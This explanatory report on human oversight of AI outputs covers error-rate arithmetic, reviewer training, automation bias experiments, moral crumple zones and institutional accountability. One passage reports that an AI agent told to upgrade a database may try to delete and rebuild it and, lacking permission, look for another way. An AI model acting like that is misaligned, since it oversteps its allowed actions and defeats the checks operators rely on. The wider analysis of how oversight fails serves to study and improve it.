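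An employer also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and two reviewers like the one in the table work independently. If either can override the AI alone, they miss 25 errors per 1,000 outputs and spoil about 88 correct ones, for a total of 113 errors, compared with 100 without any review. If both must agree to override, they miss 75 errors but spoil only about two correct outputs, for a total of 77. Requiring agreement leaves fewer errors here, but it could be the wrong choice where a missed error is much more harmful than a false alarm.

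### What training has to change

Training for reviewers should raise *d*, lower *f*, or both. Training that raises *d* can still increase errors if it also raises *f*. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a course warns staff to be suspicious of it. If *d* rises from 50% to 70% but *f* rises from 5% to 10%, the final error rate rises from 9.5% to 12%. A course that raises *d* only to 60% but lowers *f* to 4% reduces the error rate to 7.6%.

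Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out rare events, explains the difference. A person can become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or just more willing to object, which raises both *d* and *f*. A general warning about automation bias may do little more than make people more willing to object, and some training has made people distrust correct answers as well as wrong ones. Teaching radiologists which images confuse the software is more likely to improve their judgment, because they learn where to look harder.

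The more accurate the AI, the more important it is for the reviewer to avoid spoiling correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, lowering the share of correct outputs spoiled (*f*) by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising the share of mistakes caught (*d*) by nine points. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it prevents as many as raising *d* by 49 points. A reviewer who spoils 5% of this second system's correct outputs would raise the error rate even if they caught every mistake, because they would add errors to 4.9% of all outputs. A reviewer who catches half of its mistakes lowers the error rate only if they spoil less than about 1% of its correct outputs.

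Evidence that training can achieve this is uneven. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the benefits of training overseers and of showing them the system's confidence seem inconsistent. Green cites research on automation in other fields and writes that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. He also cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more. A reviewer who knows how a system works may therefore still miss its failures.

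Training other staff can lower *e* itself, so that fewer errors reach the reviewer. Operators can learn not to use the software on the kinds of scan it handles badly, and maintainers can learn to notice drift and suspend the software.

### How automation wears down the reviewer

A reviewer's skill can fade after training ends. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why. Designers who see people as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

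Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. After a long period of watching the machine, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. The operator also lacks a sense of what the process is doing. In plants under manual control, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it. Emergencies also require unusual adjustments, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average.

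Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Lisanne Bainbridge's most fundamental objection in "Ironies of Automation" is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then give the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it is working. If a computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its decisions in real time. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgment was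 not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting its decisions.

Bainbridge's argument applies better to an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions in a few minutes than to software that reads scans, because a radiologist can study the same scan at a reasonable pace and stays in practice by reading every case. Reviewers may also know things that the system does not, and under the formula even a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can help by overriding it selectively. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of plant operators, pilots and attention. Her argument gives good reason to expect reviewers' skills to decline, but no estimate of how quickly a doctor's would.

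Bainbridge proposed giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or regular simulator practice if that was impractical. Classroom teaching alone was not enough, she argued, because people forget theory they never apply. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving as well as responses to known faults. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions did not cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops this point, arguing that training and procedures often treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt.

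Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely step in. The error formula supports this for reviewers. As an AI system improves, its reviewer has to be better at telling errors from correct outputs but sees fewer errors to learn from. An employer might cut the training budget because the system makes few errors, just when the reviewer needs more practice.

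Sometimes a safeguard should not rely on a person. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and inexpensive. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise.

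Some of his evidence concerns people who catch too few errors, such as London police who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Other evidence concerns harmful overrides. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges' decisions are harder to classify as errors, because a judge may properly consider things that a risk score leaves out. But the racial disparity among defendants with the same score is a serious warning that discretion can add bias.

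Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people can never oversee an algorithm. There is much stronger support for the claim that governments adopted these policies without checking whether people could.

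Green's other objection is that human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court said it would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence is useless, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough.

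Review can improve a tool without making it fit for use. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The reviewer from the table would catch half of such a system's errors, but about 48% of the results would still be wrong. Green adds that even perfect review could not justify a tool that violates people's rights when it works as intended.

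He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green would include police facial recognition. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion:

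| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people to oversee an algorithm would first have to show that they could do it. Researchers would test the arrangement on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm came into use. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. After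 adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

The proposal also has drawbacks. Experiments and public approval take time, and while an agency waits, its staff keep making decisions unaided, with their own errors and biases. A council can judge whether a use is acceptable but may not be qualified to evaluate an experiment. People also behave differently in a test than at the end of a long shift. Still, agencies could keep human reviewers but would first have to prove that they are useful, which the AI Act does not require. Green accepts that better methods, including cognitive forcing, may improve oversight.

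### When the reviewer takes the blame

Assigning responsibility to a reviewer can also protect those who had more control from blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

Early news coverage of Three Mile Island blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse by shutting off the pumps, but the plant's designers had given them misleading instruments, and its managers had known for weeks about the faulty equipment that started the accident. Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall.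 News reports concentrated on the pilots and said less about the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other aircraft, or about how little manual flying the two junior pilots had done.

Regulation can reinforce this pattern. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, the failure is officially the pilot's. A similar problem could arise under the AI Act if a provider supplies a warning about automation bias and a stop button, but a tired reviewer does not heed the warning or press the button.

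Operators do sometimes make serious mistakes, and one could object that excusing them would remove a reason to be careful. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable when machines cannot be, but she objects to holding only the operator accountable when designers and managers can be too. She also doesn't think that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the software and its manufacturer. The accidents became public slowly, after months of investigation, and the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish's evidence is a few well-known cases, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

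Training can make the unfairness worse or better. If a company gives its reviewers a course but no time to check anything, the certificate makes them easier to blame. A company can also blame staff it left unprepared. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of Boeing, which at first blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators later found that Boeing had misled the regulator about an automated flight-control system, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it adequately.

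### Named accountability instead of repeated approval

Some technology companies question whether a person should approve each action an AI agent takes. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he compares reviewers to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but lose that discipline after weeks of false ones. Brandwine calls this normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice.

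In the formula, *d* falls with each routine approval. A reviewer who has stopped reading the requests has a *d* near zero and changes only the record of who approved the action. IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", which is close to Elish's concern. Brandwine offered an analogy and his own experience, but no measurements of how quickly reviewers' performance declines. Records of how people respond to approval requests are a better test of his claim.

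Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", which means that the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record its actions as taken by the agent on behalf of a particular employee, rather than by the employee. Amazon hopes this will make people think more carefully before they deploy an agent.

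Accountability alone does not stop a harmful action in progress, so Amazon also relies on technical limits, including bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine admits that none of these is foolproof. An agent told to upgrade a database may try to delete and rebuild it, and if it lacks permission, it may try another way. He reports much better results when Amazon tells the agent why the action would do harm.

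The employee who deployed that agent could easily become a moral crumple zone. They chose to use it, but they may not have set its permissions, and they could not have predicted everything it would try. Named accountability is fairer if it also covers the people who built the agent, decided what it could access, and set the deadline. After an incident involving one of Amazon's AI tools, Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* accused the company of blaming its own engineers to protect the tool. Amazon's proposed fix was mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, which again depends on a person paying attention to each request.

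## Experiments on whether qualified people catch AI errors

Nobody has a full list of the mistakes an AI system makes in ordinary work, so researchers can't count the ones a reviewer misses. Instead, they choose cases with known right answers, attach wrong AI advice to some of them, and ask qualified people to decide each case. They can then measure two terms in the error formula, *d*, the share of wrong advice that reviewers correct, and *f*, the share of right advice that reviewers change to a wrong answer.

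A person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system suggested a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some of the physicians saw it. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who did not see it. The AI's influence therefore accounts for perhaps 17 of the 57 percentage points, and chance could explain even that difference. An experiment that does not measure how people perform unaided can overstate how often AI errors mislead reviewers.

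### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether doctors notice when a reliable AI system begins to fail. The 48 participants listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the AI system. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians (who practise under supervision), and 11 were experienced doctors.

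The researchers told all participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand so that it was wrong on one of the ten recordings in the first block, four of ten in the second, five of ten in the third and all ten in the fourth and last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

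Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so even if every participant missed the one planted error, they must have changed nearly one in ten of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the two middle blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI, so they were rejecting some of its bad advice, but they were less accurate than people working unaided. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of the recommendations and followed 42%.

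Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these answers did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder recordings or tiredness do not explain the decline.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had deteriorated, and 18 (37.5%) did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A doctor can evidently reject several bad recommendations without concluding that the software is faulty. This is a problem for hospitals that rely on user complaints to detect drift.

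Participants also seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers had dropped by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgment. If so, giving staff a system's validation results in training could make later failures harder to notice.

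The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings, always played in the same order. The last block combined two faults, so the results cannot show which one affected participants more. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. Adjusting for work experience did not change the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

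### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

To test cognitive forcing, Schlicker and colleagues had one group answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. They expected this group to reject more wrong advice than the group that saw the recommendation at the start, but the two groups performed about equally well across the whole experiment. In the last block, the group that answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that the procedure does harm, and there is no sign of a benefit. The first group's unaided answers in that block were more accurate than its final ones, so some participants changed a right answer to a wrong one.

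In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that the AI similarly swayed the pathologists who estimated tumour cells. Its figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. However, they had made those earlier estimates at least two weeks before and may not have remembered them. Schlicker's participants had committed to their own answers moments earlier, so that study is the better test of cognitive forcing.

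Other experiments have been more favourable. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. The review also cites a study in which three versions of the procedure did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The procedures worked especially badly for participants with a low "need for cognition", who are less inclined to think hard about a problem. *Communications of the ACM* reports the same pattern from research at Harvard, where people who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. Participants also disliked the procedures. An employer who introduces cognitive forcing may therefore improve the work of its most careful reviewers and do little for the others.

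The effort of checking may explain some of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. When an AI labels a heart sound "abnormal", verifying is no easier, because the doctor has to listen to the whole recording again. It is easier when head-scan software highlights a suspected bleed, since the radiologist can look straight at the marked region. But when the same software reports no bleed, the radiologist has to read the entire scan to check.

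Cognitive forcing may still be useful for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. It also leaves a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. Once the right diagnosis is known, an employer can use the record to calculate how often staff changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one after seeing the AI's answer, and how often they changed a right one to a wrong one.

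### What experience adds

In the best-known experiment on expertise, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

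| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, the most and least experienced radiologists differed by less than three percentage points, so a hospital that watched its radiologists work with accurate software would see almost no difference between them. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

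Even so, when the AI's rating was wrong, they followed it or chose another wrong one more than half the time. They also gave a wrong rating to about 18% of the images the AI had rated correctly. At those rates, the error formula implies that their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong on more than about 28% of images.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate, and if radiologists would have misjudged them without AI, the fall in accuracy overstates the harm done by the advice. The most experienced group also had only five members.

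*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another experiment, which did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The readers were few and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the comparison makes it much harder to blame difficult images for the cancers that readers missed when they had the AI.

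The benefit of expertise is less consistent in other studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, identifies 13 studies that examined the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. Wrong advice often lowered performance, and in the studies that compared experts with others, experts were less likely to follow it. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in Rosbach's experiment, but experience made no measurable difference in Schlicker's. This may be because the mammogram readers and pathologists were specialists doing their own kind of work, while the doctors listening to heart sounds came from many specialties and only 11% of the sample worked in cardiology. If so, an employer should look for experience with the particular task, because a medical degree or a senior title would be a poor substitute.

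Specialists do not always defer to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group consisting mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgment. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists read mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist.

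Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be the deference people show to any adviser they think competent. Knowing about AI does not remove this deference, since physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course also reasoned less well when they received wrong advice.

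### When the advice is unfair

A biased system can be harder to review than an inaccurate one, because each of its recommendations may look reasonable. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied this problem with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

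Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one kind of model. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had actually performed. They told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair model that it would not.

The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. They followed both kinds of model to the same small extent. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

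Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, but the generic model turned it into a preference for men, so human review let some of the model's bias through. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with a model as without one.

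Thirteen of the professionals took part in interviews or workshops afterwards. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Training could provide the guidance, but the employer would have to collect the outcomes of those decisions and share them with staff.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a very different rate of agreement in a University of Washington experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Names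 and memberships of student or cultural associations indicated race.

With four qualified candidates and three places, every valid shortlist had two people from one group and one from the other. Participants did not significantly favour either group when they had no AI advice or even-handed advice. When the simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, 90% of shortlists had a White majority, compared with 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. The researchers also tested a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models. This AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and 75% of shortlists had a White majority.

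Participants who thought the recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them. Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those used in some workplace bias training, chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often. That effect is uncertain because none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

Several differences could explain why the European professionals barely followed the AI and the American volunteers nearly copied it. Gaudeul and colleagues warned their participants about the bias and paid them for good choices. Wilson and colleagues did neither. Their candidates were also equally good, so participants had little besides the recommendation to choose between them, and following it did not mean picking someone worse. Their 90% figure shows how strongly a recommendation can sway a choice between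 equal candidates. Recruiters often face near-ties, so this result is important, but it does not show that they would pass over a clearly better applicant because software recommended someone else.

One experiment suggests that the form of an AI's advice can matter more than the reviewer's profession. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The researchers randomly assigned each man's race and religion.

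Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed detectable bias. When a biased model recommended an action, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for White men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts showed similar effects, and clinical expertise gave no significant protection. But when the same biased model flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, the disparities disappeared in both groups. Clinicians still made some use of flags from an unbiased model. The summaries stated race openly, which may have made participants more careful, so the study's design could partly explain the absence of bias without AI.

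### Why a single case rarely reveals discrimination

When the AI in Wilson's experiment recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, about 95% of the qualified White candidates reached the shortlist, compared with about 55% of equally qualified candidates from the other group. But every valid shortlist had to contain two people from one group and one from the other, so a manager checking a single list would have found nothing to object to.

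Wilson and colleagues could detect the bias because they knew the candidates were equally qualified, chose the names themselves, and added up the results of hundreds of shortlists. A recruiter sees each applicant under only one name, so they cannot tell what the software would have recommended under a different one.

Counting outcomes by group can help reveal bias, but it takes many cases. Suppose screening software accepts 60% of the applicants from one group and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. A reviewer would need the results for about 170 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a conventional statistical test. A recruiter may take months to see that many applicants, and a large employer will divide them among several recruiters. Real applicants also differ in qualifications, which makes the comparison harder.

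Sometimes the bias comes from a design decision that reviewers never see. Sánchez describes how Obermeyer and colleagues audited software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used past medical spending to measure how ill patients were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could have disagreed with it, but would have had no reason to suspect a pattern.

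Qualified reviewers may fail to act on even an obvious sign of bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen listed gender and nationality among the reasons for each applicant's grade and showed how much they counted, but the professionals did not discount the biased advice.

Finding discrimination therefore depends on reviewing many decisions together. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and software companies may be better placed to do this than a busy doctor. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that organisations examine overrides, since reviewers can use them to reintroduce preferences that the developer had removed.

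### How far the results apply to ordinary work

Experiments usually plant errors far more often than AI systems make them in practice. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the test images, and Schlicker's was eventually wrong every time. Sánchez argues that the mammogram experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but cannot establish how large the effect is in routine screening.

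The error rates are also hard to compare because studies use different denominators. The 7% figure for Rosbach's pathologists is a share of all their AI-assisted estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment misread 80% of the images that came with wrong advice. Those mistakes make up about 24% of all their test readings, and some would have happened without the AI. If an AI is wrong only 2% of the time, its wrong advice cannot overturn more than 2% of decisions, even if reviewers always follow it.

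A high error rate could make people in an experiment more alert than they would be at work, and the experiment would then overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. Somebody who has just seen three bad recommendations has a reason to look closely at the fourth, whereas a radiologist whose software is nearly always right does not. Errors that researchers insert by hand may also be easier to spot than real ones, which tend to occur on images that also confuse people.

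Other features of the experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. No patient suffers if a participant is careless, and most of these experiments did not reward accuracy. The doctors listening to heart sounds could not examine the patient, check vital signs or ask a colleague. At work, a doctor who is unsure can order another test.

Participants' short exposure to the AI could distort the results in either direction. Wilson's participants spent about 25 minutes on the experiment, and Dratsch's radiologists had ten correct ratings from which to learn to trust the system. Years of accurate results might produce much deeper trust and some loss of skill. But people who use a tool for years could also learn where it fails, provided somebody tells them when it was wrong.

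Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than its absolute rates, because the gap between experienced and inexperienced radiologists, or between a flag and a recommendation, is less likely to depend on the artificial setting than the percentage of errors caught. A hospital could measure that percentage for its own radiologists with the airports' method of adding test cases to the queue, using old scans with known diagnoses and wrong AI labels, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on the reports.

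## Trials of training for people who use AI

Radiologists with more than 15 years' experience resisted wrong AI advice better than their junior colleagues, but hospitals need competent reviewers sooner than that. Employers hope that training can partly substitute for experience, and Article 4 of the AI Act is based on the same hope.

A teacher can explain how AI works and how it fails. Learners can practise with a tool that makes mistakes, so that they see its failures before a patient or customer is affected. They can also get feedback on when they were wrong to accept or reject an output. Courses often mix these methods, but each could affect a reviewer differently. Most of the trials are small, and many used students or online volunteers.

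### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The trial that comes closest to professional work is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

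Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know each participant's group, marked the answers. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

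Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, although only three had errors. If the errors did not affect the physicians' work on the other three, scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

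All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that bad advice still affected trained physicians, but not whether training reduced the effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or the same 14. Measuring the difference would have required a comparison group of physicians who had not taken the course.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who receives a mistaken laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot rule this out because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. In the experiment described earlier, identical wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, which supports the objection. The danger to the patient is the same either way, but if the source hardly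 matters, physicians may need practice in testing any suggestion against the patient's symptoms more than lessons about AI.

### Separating training from access to AI

In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers trained 60 physicians to use AI and then randomly gave some of them access to an AI model, while the rest used only conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Because both groups received the training, this difference reflects access to the model and doesn't show whether the training worked.

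Everyone in that trial had the training, so it isolates the benefit of access to the model among trained physicians. In its announcement of the study, the university (LUMS) nevertheless concludes that access alone is not sufficient and that training is essential. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the abstract of a talk by Qazi, goes further and credits the 27.5 points to the AI-literacy course itself, although everyone in the trial took it. It also describes the 14-point loss in the other trial as relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had error-free AI advice.

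Only a trial that randomly assigns the training itself could establish how much training helps. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh and colleagues, tested 50 physicians without selecting them for AI training. Sánchez gives their median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. Access to AI raised scores by 27.5 points in the Pakistani trial but by only about two in this one. Training might explain the difference. However, the Pakistani physicians who worked without AI scored 43%, so they had much more room to improve, and the two trials used different versions of the model.

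### What people learn from an explanation

A short text is the cheapest form of training. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a brief general introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT generates text, gave examples of its mistakes and offered advice on using it. The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use each answer. Four of the answers were wrong.

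Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the text made students reject more of the right answers (36.8%, compared with 19.1%), and this difference was statistically significant.

Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Even if they had always found it, readers of the longer text would have finished with more wrong answers, about 43% compared with 37.5%. The study's design exaggerates this increase, because Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the choices once a student rejected it. At work, a sceptical reviewer can redo the problem and return to the AI's answer.

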